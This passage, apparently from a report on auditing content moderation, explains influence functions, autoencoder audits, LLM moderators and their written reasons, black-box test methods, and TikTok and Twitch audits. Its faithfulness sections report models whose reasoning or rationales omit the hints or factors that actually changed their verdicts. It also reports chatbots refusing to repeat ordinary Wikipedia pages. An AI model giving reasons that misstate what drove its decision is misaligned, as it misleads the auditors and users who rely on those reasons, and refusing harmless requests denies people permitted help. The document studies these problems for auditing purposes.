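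The Hessian is also the main reason influence estimates are unstable in deep networks. The formula effectively divides by it, and it is close to zero in the many directions where the error hardly changes. If the true value in one direction is 0.001 and the software estimates 0.002, that part of the influence is wrong by a factor of two. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) attributes much of the fragility to a similar problem in the networks' internal representations. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), looking for training texts with similar activations worked better than influence functions, with or without the Hessian.

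Results also depend on the task. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) shows the ten training images that contributed most to one mistake in each of two datasets. All ten were mislabeled in a set of handwritten digits, but only three were in a set of chest X-rays. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark of methods for tracing outputs to training data, shows that these methods became much worse at finding toxic training examples when the data also contained examples of safe responses, many of which they wrongly identified as unsafe. In moderation, they might similarly misidentify posts that condemn hate speech as hate speech.

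Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) partly defend influence functions in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. Because training involves chance, they ask how a training post affects the range of networks that training could produce, and they show that influence functions arise naturally as an answer. On this view, an estimate that fails to predict one particular retraining run isn't necessarily wrong. The defence is only partial because a user whose post was removed was judged by one particular network.

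The most direct check is to remove the most influential posts, retrain the network and see whether the verdict changes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a study that did this with the top 10% of examples. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training language models on examples with high or low influence scores raised or lowered their rate of harmful behaviour, as predicted. But the researchers could not explain why those examples mattered, and the most influential ones differed between models.

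### What an auditor gains and what it costs

With input-output tests, an auditor has to guess which words or groups the classifier might get wrong. Autoencoder features can suggest where to look. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that shows which texts activate each feature and what mistakes the classifier makes on them. The paper demonstrates the tool on news articles. An auditor of a hate speech classifier could use it to find a feature whose posts have an unusually high false positive rate, read those posts, and discover that they are all in a dialect that no test set covered. The auditor could then ablate the feature to see whether the mistakes disappear.

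White-box methods can also test the effect of a property that is difficult to change in the text itself. For example, rewriting a post in another dialect may also change its tone, but an engineer can leave the text as it is and shift the network's activations along a dialect direction. Influence functions can point to mislabelled training posts, which querying the finished classifier would not reveal.

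Probes and TCAV require few resources once an auditor has the model. Nejadgholi and colleagues needed only 100 short sentences for each level of sentiment and 1,000 unlabelled tweets. Autoencoders require far more, because each layer needs its own. One of the *Qwen-Scope* sets for Qwen3-8B has about 65,000 features for each of the model's 36 layers, which each have 4,096 activations. The set has roughly 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model. A platform that uses the model unchanged can download these autoencoders for free, but one with its own model would have to train new ones. Autoencoders may also become outdated, since Chandna and colleagues found that the parts of a model responsible for bias changed after fine-tuning, even when the new training had nothing to do with bias.

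Influence functions require the training data as well as the weights. The full Hessian of a network with 100 million weights would have 10 quadrillion entries, so software has to approximate it. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses an approximation that works for language models with billions of weights. An auditor would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the data, because *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) warns that attackers could manipulate influence scores to conceal unsafe examples. Checking the estimates by retraining takes about as much computation as the original training for each set of posts the auditor wants to test.

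## Explanations that language models write for their own decisions

An LLM moderator can write a reason for its decision without the white-box access and heavy computing needed to trace a decision through a network's features or training posts. The woman who posted about the bus could receive a sentence that names a rule and describes how her post broke it. That would be easier to understand than a list of attributions, but it might not accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

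### From a written policy to a verdict

The LLM moderator gpt-oss-safeguard is well documented, and anyone can download it in two sizes, 120b and 20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the model takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing and gives a verdict. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a study of software that reviews conversations, still used both versions as baselines in November 2026.

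OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria for violating and acceptable content, and a few short examples close to the boundary. The model writes its reasoning in a separate channel, then answers in the format the policy specifies. The answer can be just a 0 or 1, or a record with the verdict, the rules that apply, a confidence level and a short rationale. The guide's sample rationale is "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing."

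The reasoning and the rationale are different kinds of evidence because only the reasoning could have influenced the verdict. A language model writes from beginning to end, and in the guide's sample the reasoning comes before the verdict and the rationale comes after it.

This design appeals to platforms because people can read the policy and easily revise it. To allow quoted slurs, for example, a platform can add a sentence and two examples, then test the new wording on old posts to see which verdicts change.

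Long policies are a problem, however. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (words or word fragments) work best, though the model can handle about 10,000. Meta's policies have more than 26,000 words, so Meta would have to shorten or divide them. The model would then apply a summary that may differ from the rules users can read.

### Published performance

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with Safety Reasoner, the company's internal version, and with general models. In the first column, a text counts as correct only if the model judged it correctly under every policy in the prompt. The other columns give F1 on two public datasets.

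| Model | Right under all policies | F1, OpenAI moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before the extra training | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |

The figures in the first column are low partly because the scoring is strict. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

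OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its language models that write reasons for their decisions. These models are also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that one of them, Safety Reasoner, examines. On a platform that worked this way, a violating post that the small classifiers missed would never receive a written reason.

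Training a model to follow a supplied policy doesn't always help. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Shieldstral, another model trained this way, and it flagged 34.2% of randomly chosen posts. A general Mistral model flagged 9.7%, while human annotators considered only 2.7% to be violations.

OpenAI developed Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for verdicts that matched those of human experts. The company put no direct pressure on the reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard during training, partly because such pressure could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Without this pressure, the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that are not in the policy. A platform can easily check whether a cited rule exists, but not whether that rule affected the verdict.

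### Whether the verdict depends on the rule

If a rule caused a verdict, replacing it with a rule that the text doesn't break should change the verdict. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by giving four models the same texts with different rules. One rule prohibited harmful intent and another prohibited usable instructions for causing harm. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates only the first, since it contains no instructions, but Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

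The table shows how often a model gave the right verdict under both criteria. Random guessing would achieve 25%.

| Model | Criteria require the same verdict, moderation data | Criteria require different verdicts, moderation data | Criteria require different verdicts, chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 38% | 6% |
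| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 24% | 15% |

The models did worse than guessing on the chatbot conversations because they often gave the same verdict under both criteria, which is always wrong for these texts. A written reason citing the rule about instructions would be misleading if the model would have flagged the text anyway.

GPT-4.1 scored features of each text, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the verdicts used as the correct labels. On 200 texts, the majority of five human annotators agreed with these labels 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. Some of the apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels, particularly for intent. None of the four models is current, so newer ones may follow the criteria more closely.

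### Whether the reason mentions the cause

Researchers can test a written reason by changing one factor in the input. Suppose an LLM moderator accepts the post about the bus but removes it when an auditor adds the line "Another moderator has already removed this post." If the written reason for the removal mentions only the slur, it leaves out the added line, which changed the verdict.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. They found that the cues changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time.

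Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who recounts both studies, extended the test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The models answered 498 multiple-choice exam questions with and without hints that pointed to a wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the answer it suggested. Young then calculated

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

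Across 10,276 influenced answers, the rate was 69.7%. It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint also mattered:

| Hint | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
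| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, from which OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, had a rate of 84.9% overall but only 16.7% for hints about an earlier answer. In an appeal, if the prompt includes the platform's first verdict, the model might follow that verdict and write a reason that discusses only the post.

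The exact rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge. A second method, which combined keyword searches with three other models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 74.8% was almost twice what Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

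A platform that shows people only the final rationale may hide much of this information. Young's companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for keywords related to the hint, in 10,506 influenced cases:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
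| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained such keywords in 93.0% of its 819 cases, but its answers never did. Young suggests that training may teach models to leave such admissions out of the answer. A simpler explanation is that the prompt included an instruction to "select exactly one answer" but no request to list influences. The reasoning is also longer than the answers, so words such as "source" or "pattern" are more likely to appear in it by chance. Models might give a more complete rationale if a policy explicitly requested one.

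*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports similar omissions in hiring, loan and university admission decisions, which are closer to content decisions than exam questions are. Some factors changed a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. Five of seven models had a gender bias of this kind, always in favour of female candidates, as Karvonen and Marks had found with résumés. The effects were 3–5%, smaller than in the earlier work.

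The same could happen with hate speech. An LLM moderator might remove a remark about Muslims with the explanation that it "generalises about a religious group", but accept the same remark about Christians. The stated reason fits both posts, so it can't explain why the verdicts differ. An auditor would discover this only by comparing the two decisions.

Searching a model's reasoning for prejudiced statements would not be enough to detect biased output. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was below 0.6 in most cases.

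If the reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't prove the reasoning had no effect, though. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the hint may influence the answer through the reasoning. In one example, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" in its reasoning as a physical path that must stay clear, which led it to the hinted answer. The reasoning describes a real step towards the answer but not what prompted that step. This may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct a misreading, but an auditor looking for bias also needs to know whether a different group name would have led to a different reading.

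### Judging reasons as arguments

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that faithfulness tests alone are poorly suited to free-form reasons. Many of these tests change the input and check whether the verdict changes, but it is hard to remove one aspect of a toxic remark and keep the sentence natural. If a post is toxic for two independent reasons, removing one may not change the verdict, as with the two words in classifier B. And a perfectly faithful explanation, such as a copy of the model's weights, would be useless to a reader.

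They propose judging the reasons as an argument instead, by five criteria:

- The reasons should be relevant to the post and should not repeat each other.
- Together, they should use all the important information in the post.
- They should also include any outside knowledge that the verdict needs.
- If the verdict is "toxic", each reason should be sufficient on its own.
- If the verdict is "not toxic", each reason should be necessary.

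The test has three stages. The model first gives a verdict with a list of reasons. The researchers then show it the list and ask whether it needs more reasons. In the last stage, they ask again, showing it one reason at a time if the verdict was toxic or leaving out one at a time if the verdict was non-toxic.

The scores depend partly on how confidently the model writes each reason:

confidence = exp(Σ sᵢ log pᵢ)

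Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i, and sᵢ is that token's share of the sentence's meaning, estimated by a separate program. Suppose a reason has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and the second carries 80% of the meaning. The confidence is 0.56, closer to the probability of the more important token. "Strength of support" combines this confidence (weight 0.8) with the reason's similarity to the post (weight 0.2).

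Mothilal and colleagues tested four models on five toxicity datasets. These are the results for Civil Comments, where higher is better:

| Model | Strength of support | Each reason sufficient | Each reason necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.591 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.559 | 0.339 | 0.107 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.701 | 0.085 | 0.047 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.544 | 0.035 | 0.326 |

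The models wrote relevant reasons but were much worse at defending them. Llama 3.3 70B upheld its complete list more than 90% of the time but usually failed to treat a single reason as sufficient. Llama 3.1 8B said its list was sufficient in about 40–60% of cases but added more reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral scored higher for necessity, but that score is misleading because the model asked for more reasons almost regardless of the verdict.

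The requirement that every reason be sufficient on its own is questionable for hate speech. A policy may prohibit calls to exclude people because of their religion. "The post names a religious group" and "the post calls for exclusion" are then both good reasons, but neither is enough without the other, as in classifier A. A model that correctly called either one insufficient would get a low score. The scoring also multiplies the score for such an answer by 0.1, which explains some of the very low figures in the table.

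Consistency does not establish the cause of a verdict either. A model's answers could support the same reason at every stage even if the group's name had determined the verdict. The method is more useful for finding reasons a platform shouldn't send to anyone, such as those the model contradicts when asked again. It requires token probabilities, which black-box access often doesn't provide. The four models are also small or old by current standards, so their scores may not apply to newer systems.

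### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Small changes to a policy can affect verdicts. OpenAI's guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually" and recommends stating which rule takes priority when rules conflict. It also warns that each additional policy in the prompt slightly reduces accuracy. According to the guide, asking for a rationale makes the model reason more carefully. A post could therefore receive a different verdict because the platform asked for a reason.

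Majumdar and colleagues found that 95–96% of predictions stayed the same when they varied how much of Bluesky's policy they supplied. Because few posts break the rules, the number of flagged posts can change greatly even when agreement is this high. If a model's flagging rate falls from 8% to 4%, it flags half as many posts, but as few as 4% of its verdicts change. On a platform with 10 million posts a day, that would be 400,000 different verdicts.

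Verdicts can also vary when nothing in the prompt changes. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software usually picks one at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities:

adjusted pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pₖ^(1/T)

The temperature T controls how much chance affects the choice. Suppose the model gives "violating" a probability of 0.6 and "acceptable" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, two runs would disagree 48% of the time. At 0.5, the adjusted probability of "violating" is 0.69 and two runs would disagree 43% of the time. At 0, the software always chooses "violating". With a reasoning model, a different word early in the reasoning can also lead to a different argument.

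Majumdar and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Young all set the temperature to 0, so their results do not show how much verdicts vary at higher temperatures. A temperature of 0 makes decisions more repeatable but hides close calls. The written reason may sound equally certain whether the model gave the verdict a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. A platform could run doubtful posts several times at a higher temperature and send those with mixed verdicts to a human reviewer.

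### What people do with the reasons

OpenAI's guide suggests that written reasons can reduce human moderators' mental effort and increase trust in automated decisions, but gives no measurements. More trust is helpful only if moderators still notice mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 removals are wrong, and a moderator who sees only the posts catches six of the mistakes. If the same moderator works faster with written reasons but catches only four, the reasons have caused over-reliance. A platform could test for this by showing reasons to only half of its moderators and including some wrong verdicts with convincing reasons.

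Two models can reach opposite decisions about a post and both give convincing reasons. Majumdar and colleagues had two annotators compare Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 on posts where the models disagreed. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which model had better support in the policy, where 1 is perfect agreement. When one model called a post rude and the other called it safe, the annotators agreed on which model had better support in 60% of cases, but on which decision was better in only 40%. The annotators were researchers, and professional moderators might agree more often.

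Better source material can make a model's reasons more informative. Das and colleagues built Mod-Guide, a tool that gives feedback on insensitive posts, using statements and explanations they had collected with Hindu and Chakma participants in Bangladesh. When someone enters a post, the tool adds similar passages from this collection to GPT-4's prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The community can add or correct explanations without retraining the model.

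The researchers asked one expert from each community to compare GPT-4's feedback on ten posts when it was given the added passages and when it was not. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where many Chakma live, that they didn't know what they were talking about. Without the passages, GPT-4 flagged nothing in it as insensitive. With them, it described the post as potentially dismissive or condescending, which the expert considered more accurate. The Hindu expert found GPT-4's feedback on idol worship without the passages mostly correct but shallow. Both versions of the feedback missed a vulgar abbreviation aimed at Indigenous women in another post.

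These results probably overstate how well Mod-Guide would handle new posts. The test statements came from the same collection that the software searched, so it could retrieve the community's explanation of the statement it was assessing. Two experts are also too few to estimate how often the feedback is right.

In a separate test, 15 people from majority and minority communities chose the most useful of five versions of feedback, which GPT-4 wrote in the role of a teacher, mediator, judge, community representative or protector of minorities. Preferences differed between ethnic Bengalis and Indigenous participants (p = 0.010) but not clearly by religion (p = 0.60), though a test this small could easily have missed a religious difference. It also measured which feedback people liked, not whether it helped them make better decisions.

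Mod-Guide's design does make it easier to test whether a retrieved passage influenced an assessment. An auditor can see which passages the software retrieved, remove one and run the post again. If removing the passage repeatedly changes the assessment, the passage influenced it, whether or not the written feedback mentions the passage.

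## Testing a content system from the outside

An auditor outside the company usually has black-box access at best. Four methods work under that limit, and each suits a different question.

| Method | What the auditor does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional test suite | Submits short texts whose correct verdict is known, grouped by type | Which kinds of speech does the system misjudge? |
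| Counterfactual pairs | Changes only the group or dialect in a text | Does that change alter the verdict? |
| Scripted accounts | Runs automated accounts that imitate users | How do a user's location and behaviour change the feed? |
| Donated data | Collects the records of real users | What did the platform show these people? |

### Test suites and counterfactual pairs

HateCheck, the source of many test sentences in earlier sections, is a functional test suite. To build it, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, which gave them a list of 59 kinds of speech to test. They kept 29 that a short English text can represent without further context and that people widely agree on how to classify. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

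Eighteen of the tests contain hateful sentences, and the other 11 contain acceptable sentences that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". The researchers wrote most sentences as templates and filled in the names of seven groups. Five trained annotators checked each sentence. For 22 sentences, fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label. The researchers dropped these and all others made from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

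A test of hate speech detection needs both hateful sentences and acceptable ones that resemble them, because a system can do very well on one kind and badly on the other. In 2020, Google's Perspective API correctly flagged 96% of hateful sentences built on a negation, such as the statement that a group's lives do not matter, but it also flagged 96% of acceptable ones such as "No immigrant deserves to die." SiftNinja, another commercial system, judged 96% of those acceptable sentences correctly, but only because it flagged very little, and it caught just 3% of the hateful negations.

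Perspective was also right about only 16% of the counter-speech sentences that quote hate. In September 2026, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was right about 84% of them, according to Wang and Song. It flagged some of the rest even though its written reason included the fact that the text was a quotation.

A good score on a public test suite is weak evidence that a system works well on a platform. The test sentences average nine words and have clear correct answers, unlike many real posts, and a developer may have trained the system on them. Coverage also differs by language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) has 27 tests in most of its ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents, so a good score in Arabic doesn't show how a system handles reclaimed Arabic slurs.

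Counterfactual pairs can reveal a bias with very few texts, because the two texts in each pair differ only in the group they mention. Suppose an auditor swaps the group in a set of posts and six verdicts change, all to the disadvantage of Muslims. If the system had no bias, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability that all six would go the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. This assumes that the six posts are independent, so six versions of the same sentence would provide much weaker evidence.

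Some studies report how often a system judges both texts in a pair correctly, a figure that adds little to ordinary accuracy. Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash on pairs of film reviews, each containing an original and a version edited to reverse its opinion. The model judged 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions correctly. If its mistakes were unrelated, it would judge both correctly in 87.9% of pairs (0.955 × 0.920), and the actual figure was 87.7%. Checking whether mistakes occur together is more informative. Hy4 Preview's mistakes on hateful sentences had a correlation of 0.55 with its mistakes on misspelled versions of them, which suggests a consistent fault.

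### Scripted accounts and donated data

Submitting texts can't reveal how a ranking model orders a feed, because the order depends on the user. Auditors therefore create accounts and have software operate them. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, used pairs of new accounts:

1. Both accounts log in through a web browser. A proxy server determines the country they appear to be in.
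2. Each scrolls through 250 recommended videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart.
3. The control account treats all videos alike. The other account does one thing differently, such as watching videos about pets and cooking for longer, or liking them.
4. The researchers compare the two feeds.

The comparison also needs a pair of accounts that behave identically, to show how much feeds differ by chance. On TikTok they differed a great deal. The researchers measured the similarity of two videos as

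similarity = hashtags that both videos have ÷ hashtags that either video has

The feeds of two identical accounts were only 10% similar on average. An auditor who compared one American and one German account without first comparing identical accounts might wrongly attribute the whole difference to location.

The choice of similarity measure can change an audit's conclusion. If two videos share two of ten hashtags, they are 20% similar under a strict measure, but 100% similar under a lenient one that counts any shared hashtag as a match. Under the strict measure, feeds in different countries were usually about a tenth as similar as feeds within the United States. Location seemed to matter much less under the lenient measure, with feeds around 65% similar across countries and 80–90% similar within the United States.

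Scripted accounts give the auditor control, but they don't behave much like people. The default account in this study watched every video to the end, up to two minutes. Mosnar and colleagues cite a study of real TikTok histories by Zannettou and colleagues, in which people left most videos before the end.

Auditors can also study the histories of real users through donated data. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, users can request records of what they watched and did on a platform and pass them on to researchers. Two donors may differ in age, interests and much else, so an auditor can't easily tell which difference caused their feeds to diverge. People who volunteer their data may also differ from other users. Scripted accounts are therefore better for testing whether a particular action changes a feed, and donated data is better for finding out what people encounter in practice.

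### How many posts an audit needs

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 4% of acceptable posts about Christians and 10% of those about Muslims. To detect this difference, an auditor needs enough acceptable posts about each group to rule out chance. For two separate samples of equal size, the standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of acceptable posts per group and p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the rates were equal, the audit would report a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

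In the example, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0384 + 0.09 = 0.1284, and the squared difference is 0.0036. The result is about 280 posts per group. Smaller differences require far more:

| False positive rates | Acceptable posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 4% and 10% | 280 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,900 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% and 1.5% | 7,700 |

The last row matters because platforms that remove posts automatically need low error rates. If people post 500,000 acceptable messages about a group each day, a false positive rate of 1.5% instead of 1% means 2,500 more wrongful removals daily. An audit with 280 posts per group would probably miss this difference.

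Someone also has to find the posts and confirm that they are acceptable. If 5% of acceptable posts are in a minority dialect, an auditor who samples at random has to collect about 154,000 acceptable posts to get 7,700 in that dialect. Searching for words typical of the dialect would take less work but could produce an unrepresentative sample.

An auditor who compares many groups needs even more posts from each. Seven groups form 21 pairs, so if the auditor tests each pair at 5% significance, about one comparison on average will show a significant difference even if the system treats all groups alike. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by 21. Detecting the difference between 4% and 10% then takes about 540 posts per group instead of 280.

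A test that finds no errors can also be misleading. If a system wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts about a group, it still has about a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

### Choosing the most informative queries

Large samples are a problem when a provider charges for each query or limits the number of queries. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, use fewer queries by choosing each batch based on the answers so far. Their method estimates the difference in AUC between two groups, where AUC measures how well the system separates violating from acceptable posts.

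The auditor starts with a large pool of labelled posts and queries the system on a small, balanced selection. Software then trains two substitute models on the returned scores. Both must reproduce these scores within a set tolerance, but one maximizes the difference between the groups and the other minimizes it. The gap between the two results indicates how uncertain the auditor still is.

Next, the software scores the remaining posts with both substitutes and queries the real system on those where they disagree most. If one substitute gives a post 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the real score will rule out at least one of them, while querying a post that both score 0.5 is likely to reveal less. The software retrains the substitutes after each batch, stops when the gap between their two results is small enough, and uses the midpoint as its estimate.

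The researchers tried the method on a hate speech classifier and on GPT-4.1-mini, which they asked to infer people's occupations from short biographies. The table shows the average number of queries needed to bring the estimate within the stated distance of the true difference. Ordinary sampling here means stratified sampling, which draws posts at random from each group.

| System and required accuracy | Ordinary sampling | Substitutes, ordinary sampling | Substitutes, active selection |
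|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier, 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Hate speech classifier, 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

For the hate speech classifier, the complete method needed 41 times fewer queries than ordinary sampling at the stricter accuracy. Most of that saving came from the substitute models. Active selection then cut the number of queries from 457 to 144, about a factor of three. The factor of 41 is uncertain because the number of queries ordinary sampling needed varied widely between runs, with a 95% interval of 1,268 to 7,652.

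That classifier was a favourable case because the researchers had deliberately biased it by reversing training labels, and it was closely related to the substitutes. With GPT-4.1-mini, a very different model with a smaller disparity, the method needed about a fifth as many queries as ordinary sampling to reach the stricter accuracy, and it did worse than ordinary sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries.

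A real auditor also doesn't know the true difference and must use the gap between the substitutes to decide when to stop. The true difference lay within that gap about 95% of the time for the hate speech classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. The method requires repeated training on graphics cards and doesn't reduce labelling, since the whole pool needs labels at the start.

### An audit of Twitch

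Few platforms allow outsiders to test their moderation without exposing other users to hate speech. For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues considered 43 large platforms and chose to test Twitch, a live-streaming service where viewers comment in a chat. Streamers can filter their chat with AutoMod, a machine-learning tool that holds suspicious messages until the streamer or a moderator approves or rejects them.

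The researchers set up streams that nobody else watched. One automated account posted comments in the chat, a second recorded those that appeared, and a third recorded those that AutoMod held back, along with the category it assigned to each. Some comments reached neither recording account. Most of these contained particular slurs, so the researchers suspect that an undocumented filter removed them before AutoMod saw them.

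They used more than 107,000 comments from four datasets and sent about 300,000 messages in total between December 2024 and January 2025. Twitch repeatedly banned their accounts, and they had to create 30 developer accounts to finish. These are the results with all four discrimination filters at the strictest setting:

| Dataset | Hateful messages caught | Acceptable messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
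| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to fool classifiers) | 41% | 41% |
| ToxiGen (machine-generated, mostly implicit) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets) | 6% | 3% |
| All | 22% | 16% |

AutoMod let through 78% of the hateful messages overall and 94% of those in the Implicit Hate Corpus. The SBIC figure includes only posts that every annotator had considered offensive, so ambiguous labels can't easily explain why AutoMod blocked so few of them. On DynaHate, AutoMod blocked hateful and acceptable messages equally often, so it did no better than chance.

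AutoMod seemed to depend heavily on slurs and swear words. About 90% of the hateful messages it missed contained no profanity, according to a language model that the researchers used to check them. When they replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur in 110 of the missed messages, AutoMod blocked all 110. Small changes to spelling or punctuation made it miss more, and some kinds of change reduced the share of sensitive phrases it caught from 100% to 4%.

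Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when someone clearly uses them in an empowering way. To test whether AutoMod allows such uses, the researchers had GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at the "some filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The stricter settings improved its overall performance by only about 1%.

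The experiment shows that AutoMod often failed to apply an exception that Twitch had published. The 98.5% is not an estimate for ordinary chat, because the researchers built every statement around a phrase likely to trigger the filter. The 16% in the table is more representative, although it also comes from datasets with many difficult cases.

The researchers also tested whether the conversation around a message affects AutoMod's decisions. It blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages when they appeared alone, and the same 35 when the researchers mixed them with 100 harmless ones. This is consistent with a filter that processes each message separately. But the harmless messages were unrelated to the hateful ones, so even a system that used context might have blocked the same 35. A better test would place the same reply after different questions.

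### How findings go out of date

An audit describes a system at one point in time, and platforms change their systems often. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce two earlier TikTok audits, one by Boeker and Urman and one by Vombatkere and colleagues. One audit's published code was incomplete, and the other's was no longer accessible. Boeker and Urman's accounts had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed its web pages, and about one in four videos was now an advertisement.

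TikTok banned five of the accounts towards the end of the study and 15 more afterwards. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to give up. A platform may also behave differently when it knows that someone is testing it.

The new results, from January and February 2025, differed considerably from those of Boeker and Urman more than three years earlier:

| | Earlier audit | 2025 |
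|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feeds for identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Action with the strongest effect | Following a creator | Watching a video |
| Effect of watching beyond 75% of a video | No significant increase | Strong when the account watched four times over |

The changed results may mean that TikTok changed its ranking model to rely more on viewing time, but they could also come from the available videos or the tests themselves. When the researchers requested their accounts' records under the GDPR, the watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. Actions on TikTok's website may not have reached the ranking model, in which case the accounts were not testing their effect. Some of the earlier work was also flawed, because accounts had watched videos that matched their interests for a smaller share of their length than other videos.

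One finding did hold up. About 36% of recommended videos matched the accounts' assigned interests, within the 30–50% that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

Repeating the same test at regular intervals makes it easier to see when a system changed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) did this with 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, using fixed versions so that later edits would not affect the results. Every two weeks, their software prompted chatbots to repeat the pages and recorded refusals. Once a week, it also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation service, a content classifier. The same procedure would work for moderation systems, although a chatbot's refusal is not a content decision on a platform.

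Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. OpenAI had not announced a change, and GPT-5 showed no similar increase. In early September, refusals of pages about abortion rose in both models. An auditor who tested the models only in July would have missed both increases.

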